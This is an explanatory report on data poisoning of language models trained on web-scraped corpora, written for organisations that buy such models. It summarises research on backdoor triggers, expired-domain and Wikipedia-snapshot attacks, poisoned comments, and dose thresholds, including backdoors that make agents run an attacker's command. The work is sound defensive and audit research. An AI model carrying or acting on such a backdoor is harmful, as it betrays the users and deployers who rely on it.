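# What training-data audits and vendor disclosures can verify about data poisoning in web-scraped corpora

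## What a buyer of an AI model wants to know about its training data

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that an AI model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. It concerns organisations that buy large language models, which write and summarise text, because developers train these models largely on text scraped automatically from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. A hospital that licenses such a model to draft discharge letters did not choose that text. It can ask the vendor whether anyone poisoned the text, but it then has to decide how much to trust the answer.

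The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), voluntary guidance from a coalition of healthcare providers, insurers and device makers, lists 69 AI-specific questions that American hospitals can ask vendors. The questions include which data trained the model, whether the vendor can trace data from their source to the model's output, what controls prevent poisoning, and whether the product relies on anyone else's models or data. For banks, the US Treasury's AI risk framework calls for due diligence on vendors' data practices, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*.

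A vendor can answer all of these questions in good faith and still sell a poisoned model. Vendors often do not collect the text themselves. Asking whether the data were poisoned also involves several separate questions, which require different evidence.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Suppose someone publishes a few hundred web pages in which the invented phrase "marmalade lighthouse" always comes just before a rhyming paragraph. A developer copies the pages along with millions of others and trains a model on them all. The trained model writes ordinary prose unless a user's request contains "marmalade lighthouse", in which case it answers in rhyme. Publishing the pages was data poisoning. The rhyming is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. The phrase is the trigger, though a trigger can also be a single word, a topic or a writing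 style. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, calls the trigger a "backdoor pattern". Other writers call a backdoor a trojan.

Somebody would notice a discharge letter written in verse, so an attacker with a purpose would pick a subtler effect. Vassilev and colleagues mention programming assistants that suggest insecure code. Backdoors are difficult for buyers to detect because they stay hidden in ordinary use. If the hospital tests the model on a thousand old letters and none contains the trigger phrase, a poisoned model may do exactly as well as a clean one. An attacker also doesn't need much text, since researchers have implanted backdoors with as few as 250 documents.

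Poisoning can do harm without producing a backdoor. Supply-chain guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), co-signed by agencies from seven other countries, also lists degraded performance and bias among the effects of poisoning. Routine testing has a better chance of detecting these than of detecting a backdoor. Someone who controls the training process or the finished model can also insert a backdoor by altering the model directly, which the literature calls model poisoning. A buyer could not detect this even by reading every training document.

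### From the web page to the hospital

Many parties handle the training text. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, copies pages from the web. Some publishers of training collections distribute only a list of addresses and leave each developer to download the pages, so the developer gets whatever the pages contain on the day of the download. The developer or a third party then removes duplicates, spam and other unwanted material to produce a web-scraped corpus.

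The training data is too large for a person to read. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) might need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text to make the most efficient use of computing power. At three quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 60,000 years to read that much.

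Next, in pretraining, the developer's software adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, until the model predicts the next token well across the whole corpus. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant using much smaller collections of example answers to imitate and human judgements about which of two answers is better. These collections may come from many contributors, which gives an attacker another way to insert poisoned data.

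The developer can then publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them and sell access over the internet. In either case, a second company may train the model further on medical text, connect it to patient records and sell it under its own name. The hospital signs its contract with this second company. Earlier problems can carry over into that company's product. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and five partner bodies warn that bad data can compromise both the model trained on it and any model built from that model. Vassilev and colleagues add that a backdoor can survive this kind of further training.

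The hospital's question about "the training data" therefore covers at least the web corpus, the post-training collections and whatever the second company added. That company may have first-hand knowledge only of what it added. So the hospital council's question about third-party models is worth asking early, because the answer shows who can answer the other questions.

### Four claims inside one assurance

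A vendor's assurance that its training data were not poisoned can rest on any of four claims. A source claim identifies the data the vendor collected. An integrity claim is that the data have not changed since a given time. A training claim is that the vendor used only these data to train the model it is selling. A cleanliness claim is that the data implanted no backdoor.

Suppose a vendor collects forty million web pages in March and accurately lists their sources. In April, an intruder breaks into the storage system and rewrites a few hundred of the saved pages. The list is still accurate, but the vendor's claim that the data is intact is now false, and a buyer could not detect this from the list.

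Now suppose there was no intruder. In March the vendor published a hash commitment, a short fingerprint computed from the files, and in December the files still give the same fingerprint, so the integrity claim holds. But the training claim fails because an engineer, to save money, started training from a model downloaded from elsewhere instead of from scratch, and text of unknown origin therefore helped shape the product.

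Without the engineer's shortcut, the corpus is unchanged and it alone produced the model, but the marmalade pages were already among the forty million when the crawler arrived. The model therefore has a backdoor even though three claims are true. The Australian Cyber Security Centre makes the same point about hashes and digital signatures, which can confirm that data match what the source published but cannot detect anything that happened before publication.

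A vendor that misdescribes its sources and keeps no fingerprints of its data may still, by luck, sell a model without a backdoor. A false source claim is a good reason to distrust the vendor, but it does not prove poisoning.

Official guidance tends to call for something weaker than a claim that the data is clean. The NSA and its partners say that nobody can simply assume web-scale datasets are free of malicious content, and they advise buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a provider's systems are free from "known compromised data". Because the certificate covers only known problems, a vendor that never looked for poison could sign it truthfully. It would still be worth having, since a vendor that knew of a problem would have to lie to sign it, but it is evidence of what the vendor knows and shows rather little about the data.

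A model can contain a backdoor even if the cleanliness claim is true, because that claim covers only the data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some simple kinds of model a provider can use exactly the prescribed data and training method and still plant a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers the method uses. All four claims could therefore be true of a model that the buyer should refuse.

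### Five levels of access

How well anyone can test these claims depends on what they can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors' access into black-box (sending inputs and reading outputs), white-box (full access to the model's inner workings), grey-box levels in between, and "outside-the-box", which covers documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results. The last category is too broad for questions about poisoning because it includes both a two-page description of a corpus and the corpus itself, and a buyer can do very different things with them. Dividing access into five levels works better here.

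Anyone can read *published documents*. They include model cards, short descriptions that developers release with a model, and the summaries of training data that some places now require by law.

*API access* means being able only to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. A hospital that pays for a hosted service has this kind of access. It may also hold other material, such as its own logs, the standing instructions it gives the model and the documents the model looks up while answering, but it has neither the weights nor the training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, describe this as the most common position for an organisation that deploys someone else's model.

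*Weight access* means having the model's parameters. The developer has them, and so does anyone who downloads an openly released model. This is far from full transparency, though people sometimes mistake it for that. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an auditor with the weights, the source code and the training procedure typically still does not have the training data.

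*Corpus access* means having the filtered training text in computer-searchable form. For most commercial models, only the developer has this access. A few developers release their full corpora, which anyone with enough storage can search.

*Full training records* consist of the crawl logs, the filtering code, the order in which documents went into training, the settings, the random numbers and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Outsiders almost never see all of these records. Someone who had them and enough computing power could in principle retrain the model and compare the result with the original.

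These levels of access are not strictly ordered because, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe, real access is often fragmentary, with weights but no data, or logs but no instructions. In their running hypothetical example, a financial advisory firm's AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause might be a poisoned training set, a corrupted document in the store that the assistant consults, a malicious instruction hidden in its input, or an update to the model. The firm can compare its logs and replay events through the parts it controls, while an outside regulator sees only the outputs. Of the three investigators, only the model's provider can test directly whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour, and it also has the most to lose from the answer.

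A vendor does not always have more access to a model or its training data than its customer does. A small company that sells a hospital a medical product built on another firm's hosted model has only API access and the published documents, which the hospital could have had without the company. If the hospital asks about the pretraining corpus, the company can only repeat what the other firm has published.

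### Honest, careless and dishonest vendors

It also matters who, if anyone, is being deceptive. An honest vendor may be the victim of an outsider who planted pages on the web. Such a vendor has accurate records and will cooperate, and its first three claims may well be true. The only difficulty is finding a few bad documents among billions, or finding the behaviour the model learned from them.

A careless vendor can make false claims without meaning to mislead anyone. It may have downloaded a corpus without checking it against a published fingerprint, or lost track of which earlier model it built on, and its sales document repeats what its staff believe happened. Asking such a vendor for records is useful even if it can't produce them, because the hospital then learns how little evidence supports the claim.

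Researchers have long worried about dishonest vendors. *BadNets* (2017) described a customer who outsources some or all of a model's training to a malicious party and gets back a model with a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that commissions a program to approve or reject loans. The bank tests the program on past applications it had set aside and finds it as accurate as promised. Meanwhile, the provider sells loan applicants a private service that gets their loans approved by changing a few digits in the requested amount. Such a vendor controls the evidence as well as the model, so it can give the buyer a clean corpus that it never used for training.

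In an intermediate case, an engineer at an honest company may falsify records that management then vouches for in good faith. The NSA and its partners also raise the threat of dishonest employees.

How much a matching fingerprint proves depends on the vendor. If an honest vendor's files match a fingerprint from March, the hospital learns that nobody has altered them since March. A careless vendor may have computed the fingerprint after the intruder altered the files, in which case the altered files will match. If the vendor is dishonest, a match proves only that these are the files somebody fingerprinted, not that the model was trained on them. A hospital seldom knows in advance which kind of vendor it faces, so for every check it needs to know how much the result depends on trusting the vendor.

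The table below shows the kind of check that each of the five levels of access allows for each of the four claims. "None" means that the level alone provides no way to test the claim.

| Level of access | Source claim | Integrity claim | Training claim | Cleanliness claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Read the vendor's list of sources | Look for a published fingerprint and its date | Read the vendor's account of the training | Read any certificate about compromised data |
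| API access | Test for memorised text from sources the vendor did not list | None | Test for memorised text from outside the declared data | Try possible triggers and examine the outputs |
| Weight access | Run the same memorisation test with finer measurements | None | Compare the weights with those of other models to find an undeclared ancestor | Search the weights and the model's internal activity for signs of a backdoor |
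| Corpus access | Look for the listed sources in the files | Recompute the fingerprint and compare | None | Search the text for poisoned documents |
| Full training records | Compare the list with the crawl logs | Follow every change from download to training | Repeat parts of the training and compare the results | Trace a suspicious behaviour back to particular documents |

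## How an outsider's text gets into a web-scraped corpus

The marmalade pages in the earlier example got into the corpus because a crawler happened to find them. Most poisoning researchers assume that an attacker can put documents into a training set, and they study the damage that follows. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money and no inside help could reliably get material into datasets that developers use. They found two ways, both of which depend on timing. Later researchers studied a route that requires only posting in a comment box.

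### Pages that change after a dataset lists them

If a training collection is only a list of web addresses, the pages can change before a developer downloads them. If a site owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can buy it and put new content at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the list's compiler and the developer see different content.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" examined ten collections, mostly of captioned images. For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Newer collections were also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

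To find out whether anyone still downloaded these collections, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. They counted a download only if a single internet address fetched at least 90% of the listed files on their domains and made few other requests there. In six months they saw more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They served no images to anyone, but tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, made a model misclassify a chosen picture as the attacker wanted in 60% of attempts.

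After this kind of attack, the content no longer matches what the compiler saw, and the domain's registration shows a new owner. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains with both signs in an older collection of 3.3 million images whose originals they had kept. They found one, owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M either, although that comparison was rougher because nobody had saved the original images. To repeat this search, an auditor needs the vendor's own download, because developers who use the same list in different months may get different data.

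After the researchers warned the maintainers, six collections added fingerprints of their files, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them. The check also rejects many harmless images. Of the 2.9 million images from the older collection that were still online, only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly, largely because websites resize and re-encode their pictures. The LAION-400M maintainers made the fingerprints optional, and three collections published after the paper first appeared had none. A vendor that built on one of these collections may therefore never have checked its download.

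Text corpora more often start from Common Crawl, a public archive that stores pages as its crawler found them. Developers who use the same crawl get the same text, so a page can't be altered between being listed and being downloaded. But if a domain changed hands before the crawler arrived, the archive holds the new owner's text. Auditors also have no trusted earlier version to compare it with, and web pages routinely change so much that a difference proves little.

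### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, often within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. If a malicious edit is live when the snapshot program reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the site five minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates that an attacker could get edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. The estimate is based on the public edit history, without any test edits. It combines how well an attacker could predict when the snapshot program would reach a given article with how long volunteers took to undo bad edits. The predictions were usually right to within about half an hour, and roughly 32% of reversions took more than an hour. For other languages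 the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, partly because smaller Wikipedias have more predictable snapshots. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusers, so nobody is likely to reach these totals, but an attacker would need only a tiny part of them.

An auditor has better records for Wikipedia edits than for expired domains. Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, including those that volunteers later reversed. Someone with access to the corpus could list the edits that were reversed shortly after a snapshot and search the training files for the deleted text. This requires the vendor to disclose the snapshot's language and date, such as "English Wikipedia, 1 June 2022", rather than just "Wikipedia".

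Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia take its snapshots in random order, or hold each one back and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. They estimated that waiting five minutes would catch 50% of the vandalism that volunteers eventually undo, and that waiting a day would catch 90%. They say they notified Wikipedia but do not report any change to its snapshots.

### Comments on other people's pages

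Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies the comment sections under articles and blog posts as a route into the web beyond Wikipedia. An outsider can write there without owning the site or breaking into it, and a crawler copies the comments along with the article.

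They estimate the chance that a poisoned comment on a randomly chosen page ends up in the corpus by multiplying three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

Each probability after the first applies only to pages that passed the previous step.

*P(injectable)* is the share of crawled pages where an outsider can add text. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them.

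*P(captured)* is the chance that a comment survives when software strips a web page down to plain text. In a test that replaced real comments in saved pages with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, 71.9% of the replacements survived.

*P(not filtered)* is the chance that the page then passes the corpus's filters. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8% of the pages. A language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of what remained, so about 5.5% of the pages passed all three.

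The estimate is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The filters removed most of the pages they checked, but mainly because of the pages' other content, not the poison. When the researchers left the original comments in place, 7.2% of pages passed, only slightly more than the 5.5% that passed with the poison. Rewording the poison using feedback from the filters did not significantly improve its chances of passing.

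Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 (0.067%). However, the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the finished corpus. Filtering removes many crawled pages, so the poisoned pages that survive would make up more than 0.13% of what is left, and the comparison understates the risk in this respect.

A bigger problem is that the 3.4% includes every page that shows comments, whether or not a stranger could post one. A separate count found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or about 23%, accepted posts without an account. If those pages are otherwise typical, an attacker who creates no accounts could reach about 0.03% of crawled pages. Moderators and spam filters would lower that further, but nobody has measured by how much, because the researchers posted only on test sites running on their own machines.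 They also tested only one set of filters. The 0.13% is best read as the share of crawled pages an attacker could reach if every page with comments accepted the poison.

Even at the lower figure, an attack that needs only about 250 documents is possible. At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, most of which have no comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, if every site accepted the post. A campaign of that size could leave many similar comments that a search of the corpus could find, though an attacker can vary the wording.

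The comment stays on the page until somebody deletes it, and the archive keeps its own copy. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing successive crawls of a page and treating newly added comments as riskier. This requires the original web pages, because once software has reduced a page to plain text, the article and the comments may run together with no marker between them.

Automated advertisements do not get an outsider's text into Common Crawl, even though anyone can pay to place one on thousands of sites. A page usually contains an empty slot that the reader's browser fills after the page loads, and Common Crawl saves the page without running the code that fills it. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million slots in the archive and found no text advertisements. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. About three quarters of the slots held content from another site in a sealed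 frame, which hides its text from the surrounding page. The only readable text they found was stray code or links that Google had generated to fill unsold space. These results cover automated advertising but not sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own page.

### From the corpus to the finished model

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues put four kinds of poison through this process. Only about 1% of the artificial-looking material, garbled answers and word-for-word repetitions, survived. Fluent claims that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3% of documents. In a test with harmful answers attached to a trigger, 70.0% of the answers survived but only 6.7% of the triggers did. Rewriting is thus a fairly good defence against backdoors with an odd-looking trigger but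 a poor one against propaganda. A trigger made of ordinary words might survive more often, but the researchers did not test one.

They also trained models on poisoned text to see whether it changed their behaviour. The text praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then tested each model on pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, and counted how often it assigned the attacker's preferred version a higher probability. An unpoisoned model did so a little more than half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added when it made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

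| Model size (parameters) | After pretraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Pretraining on poisoned data had about the same effect on models of every size, but post-training on clean data removed more of that effect in the larger ones. About a seventh of it remained in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and none remained when the researchers wrote the poison as plain text, without labels such as "User" and "Assistant".

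This is encouraging for buyers, but commercial models are far larger than these and go through different post-training. The poison also had no trigger, so ordinary post-training examples could correct the bias directly. Those examples are less likely to correct a behaviour that appears only after a phrase they never contain, and Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors from pretraining did persist. On the other hand, 0.1% of tokens is a lot of poison. Even if 0.13% of documents carried a 37-word comment, the comments would make up a much smaller share of the tokens. With a hundredth as much poison, the largest model still shifted by 11.2 points after pretraining and by 2.3 after post-training.

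### Attempts in the wild

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote, but people have since openly attempted one. Poison Fountain, a service that appeared around the start of 2026, is meant to damage AI models by feeding bad data to the crawlers that collect their training text. Futurism, citing The Register, reported an anonymous source's claim that its members work for major American AI companies. Website owners who take part pass crawlers' requests to the service, which returns newly generated text and code containing deliberate mistakes.

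Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 of its responses, checked a sample of 322 by hand, and found errors in 68% of the sample, such as false facts and programs with broken logic. They then ran the collected responses through copies of the filters behind several public corpora. The filters for StarCoder2, a family of programming models, passed 93.6% of the code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The C4 filters passed 50.8% of the text, FineWeb's 13.0% and DCLM's 0.1%. Most of the rejected text failed a rule that most words must contain a letter, which also removes much genuine technical documentation. The filters responded to the format, and none checked whether the content was true.

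Zhang and colleagues found 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own address in Common Crawl's releases for January to June 2026, along with hundreds from two "tarpits", tools that trap crawlers in endless pages of generated nonsense. They also searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a released training corpus, and found one page from a tarpit called Nepenthes. The edition of FineWeb they searched ends in June 2025, before Poison Fountain launched, so it could not contain that service's output.

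The 14 documents are a minimum, because Zhang and colleagues could search only for disclosed addresses, and a website that takes part without disclosing it would serve the poison under its own name. Someone who opened the same page in a browser might see nothing wrong, because the site sends the poison only to crawlers. Searching for known examples does not help much either, because the service writes new text for each request. Every error the team confirmed by hand appeared only once in the 2,000 responses. The crawler's stored copy, with its address and date, may be the only evidence.

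Other well-known cases probably involved live web search rather than training. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him the world's best hot-dog-eating technology reporter. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim in less than 24 hours. That is far too fast for a developer to collect the page, train a model on it and release the model, so despite the post's title, the chatbots had almost certainly looked the page up while answering. Web search probably also explains a case in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), in which a group spreading false stories got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A hospital can often check whether search or training is the cause by asking the same question with web search turned off. If the false answer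 disappears, the problem is more likely to lie in the search results than in the model's training.

None of these cases shows that outsiders changed a released model by poisoning its pretraining text. Zhang and colleagues trained no models on what they collected, and one nonsense page among hundreds of millions is unlikely to have a noticeable effect. Poison Fountain's mistakes differ from one response to the next, so they seem better suited to making a model worse overall than to teaching it a particular backdoor. Still, the lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance, because backdoors are hard to notice and outsiders can rarely connect a model's odd behaviour to documents they have never seen.

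### Ordinary pages on reputable sites

Suppose the hospital's vendor publishes an accurate list of the websites in its corpus, and the list includes a respected newspaper. That single entry would cover both the newspaper's reporting and a poisoned comment under one of its recipes. Removing little-known sites from the list would not remove the comment. If the vendor lists only "Common Crawl", a reader can't tell from the list that the newspaper is in the corpus.

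The hospital would learn more by asking how the vendor handled individual pages, including whether it removed comments before training, which Wikipedia snapshots it used, and whether it checked files downloaded from lists against published fingerprints. The most important question is whether the vendor kept each page's address, capture time and original copy. With those, an investigator who finds a suspicious sentence in the corpus can go back to the page and see whether the newspaper or a stranger wrote it.

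## How few poisoned documents are enough

An outsider who can get a few hundred documents into a web-scraped corpus is a threat only if a few hundred can change the model. Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of it. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If the share were what mattered, larger models would be safer, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to write more documents to reach the same share.

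### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They trained each of the 24 combinations of model size, corpus size and poison count three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

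Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its prompt. To measure this, the researchers prompted each model with the openings of 300 documents that were not in its training data, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is. A score of 100 means, roughly, that the average token had a one-in-a-hundred chance of coming next. The researchers judged that a rise of 50 was enough to make the text noticeably worse.

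With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. For the largest model, the successful dose works out as follows:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% of the training data

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data, about 22 times their share of the larger model's data, but the attack worked no better. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which would offset the dilution. Clean text never contains the trigger, which probably also helps the attacker, because training on billions more clean pages adds nothing that contradicts the backdoor.

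### Why 250 is not a universal threshold

The researchers then tried to teach a model a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They continued training a half-trained copy of Pythia, an openly released model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched languages about equally often, whatever the share.

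The number of poisoned examples needed was higher, though. In one test, the team trained Pythia on batches made up entirely of poison. A batch is the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. The backdoor took hold after four batches, or about 4,100 examples. Concentrating the poison this way probably explains some of the difference from 250, since the team found that each poisoned example had less effect when a batch contained many of them. It made no difference whether Pythia was a quarter, half or almost all of the way through its original training.

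Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, gave similar results. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model released by Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the training set from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones it took. A formula fitted to the results gives the attack success rate (ASR) for a training set of *n* examples, of which *b* are poisoned:

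ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

For the success rate to stay the same as *n* grows, 0.86^b × log n must remain constant. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 multiplies log n by 5/3, which three or four more poisoned examples are enough to offset. The team warns that other formulas would fit about as well, so this one is best read as describing the range they tested.

The researchers also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, again across datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But in the smallest dataset, changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example alters the model, raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. A vendor's training settings, which buyers seldom know, can therefore matter more than the size of its corpus.

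More training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia the decline was slow and depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, though they could not explain why. Pythia also became less likely to respond to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which makes it harder for an auditor to find the backdoor by testing similar phrases. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start, 100,000 later clean examples removed almost all of the effect.

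This work has three main gaps. First, the models were taught to produce gibberish, a nuisance that a hospital would notice at once and that may be easier to teach than something subtle. Second, the largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. Third, the researchers put the poison straight into the training data, where no filter could remove it. A filter that rejects improbable text would easily catch random tokens, and even some fluent poison would be lost before it reached the corpus, as happens with poisoned comments.

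### What survives post-training

The models hospitals buy have usually been through post-training. Souly and colleagues did not post-train their gibberish models, but they tried a rough substitute on the German-switching ones, fine-tuning them on German questions with English answers to discourage unwanted German. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples reduced it to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. This test favours the defender, because the corrective examples targeted exactly the behaviour the attacker had planted. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't write examples against it, though ordinary safety training may happen to cover it.

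Zhang, Rando and colleagues had run a more realistic experiment a year earlier. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then post-trained the models. They tested four behaviours separately.

The backdoor that made models produce gibberish survived, and in some models it worked on every prompt that contained the trigger. A backdoor that made the model repeat its prompt also survived. In a hospital's system, the prompt might include the vendor's confidential instructions or a patient's notes. A third kind of poison, which also survived, had no trigger and taught the model to prefer one product to another or to believe a false claim, such as that California is larger than Texas.

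The fourth backdoor was supposed to make the model comply with harmful requests, but it didn't. After post-training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones by the researchers' measure, though the trigger still often made them ramble incoherently. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier found that safety training failed to remove backdoors, but they had inserted theirs by fine-tuning after pretraining. Zhang's team suspected that their own models might have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly.

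They also looked for the smallest amount of gibberish poison that would survive post-training. It had a clear effect at 0.001% of the data (a million tokens) but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). Souly's team found their threshold between 100 documents (168,000 tokens) and 250 documents (420,000 tokens). The ranges overlap, which is reassuring because the two experiments used different documents and measures, and only the earlier one included post-training.

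### Harmful commands take more poison

Many companies now use models as agents, which run commands on a computer as well as writing text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent download and run an attacker's program, which would be worse than making it produce gibberish. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents with three rounds of post-training on unpoisoned data.

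At a dose of 0.1%, poisoning could make an agent run the command when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could turn up in ordinary work. With this trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. A rare string of symbols worked much less well, with a rate of 10.5% in the largest model. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never ran the command, and they did about as well as clean ones on tests of ability.

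But 0.1% of that corpus was about 500,000 documents. When the researchers reduced the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the largest agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the total in the 250 documents that were enough to make models produce gibberish. This result comes from a single training run with the weaker trigger. Nobody has reported the effect of 2,500 documents with the stronger one.

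| Study | Behaviour | Poison (tokens) | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 420,000 | Not tested |
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Gibberish | 1 million | Survived |
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Repeating the prompt | 100 million | Survived |
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests | 100 million | No measurable effect on safety |
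| Hu and colleagues | Running a command, file-path trigger | 100 million | 92.7% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a command, rare trigger | 500,000 | 1.4% of prompts |

The evidence for the 250-page figure covers only gibberish output from models that had not been through post-training, so it does not justify telling a hospital that 250 web pages can make its model do anything an attacker likes. The newer work does not settle whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters for harmful commands, because all three models were trained on the same amount of text. Its results suggest that larger models are more vulnerable, at least up to 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect this to continue in commercial models, which are far larger, but could not afford to test it.

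They also found that plain prose describing the rule worked better than imitation conversations showing the agent obeying it. With the file-path trigger, the conversations achieved only 3.2%. Someone searching a corpus only for text that looks like assistant chats would have missed the more effective poison.

### Medical misinformation

A hospital may worry more about a model that gives wrong medical advice than about one with a secret trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, February 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public training corpus, by replacing some of its text with medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system behind the study, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

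False medical claims planted in training data need no trigger, so a doctor's ordinary question could bring out the false answer. It is less clear than with triggered poison that a fixed number of documents would be enough at any scale, because a false claim about a vaccine has to compete with every accurate page on the subject, and a larger corpus contains more of those pages. An invented trigger doesn't have this competition because it doesn't appear in clean text.

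The researchers proposed checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. A hospital could do this with API access alone. The check can't verify facts the database lacks or detect a backdoor whose trigger never comes up.

Later medical papers treat poisoned training data as one of several risks. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* cites evidence that poisoned models can still score well on common benchmarks, and recommends testing models with deliberate misinformation. It also argues that for systems that look up documents or act as agents, malicious instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* is also about attacks made after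 pretraining.

### Poison added after pretraining

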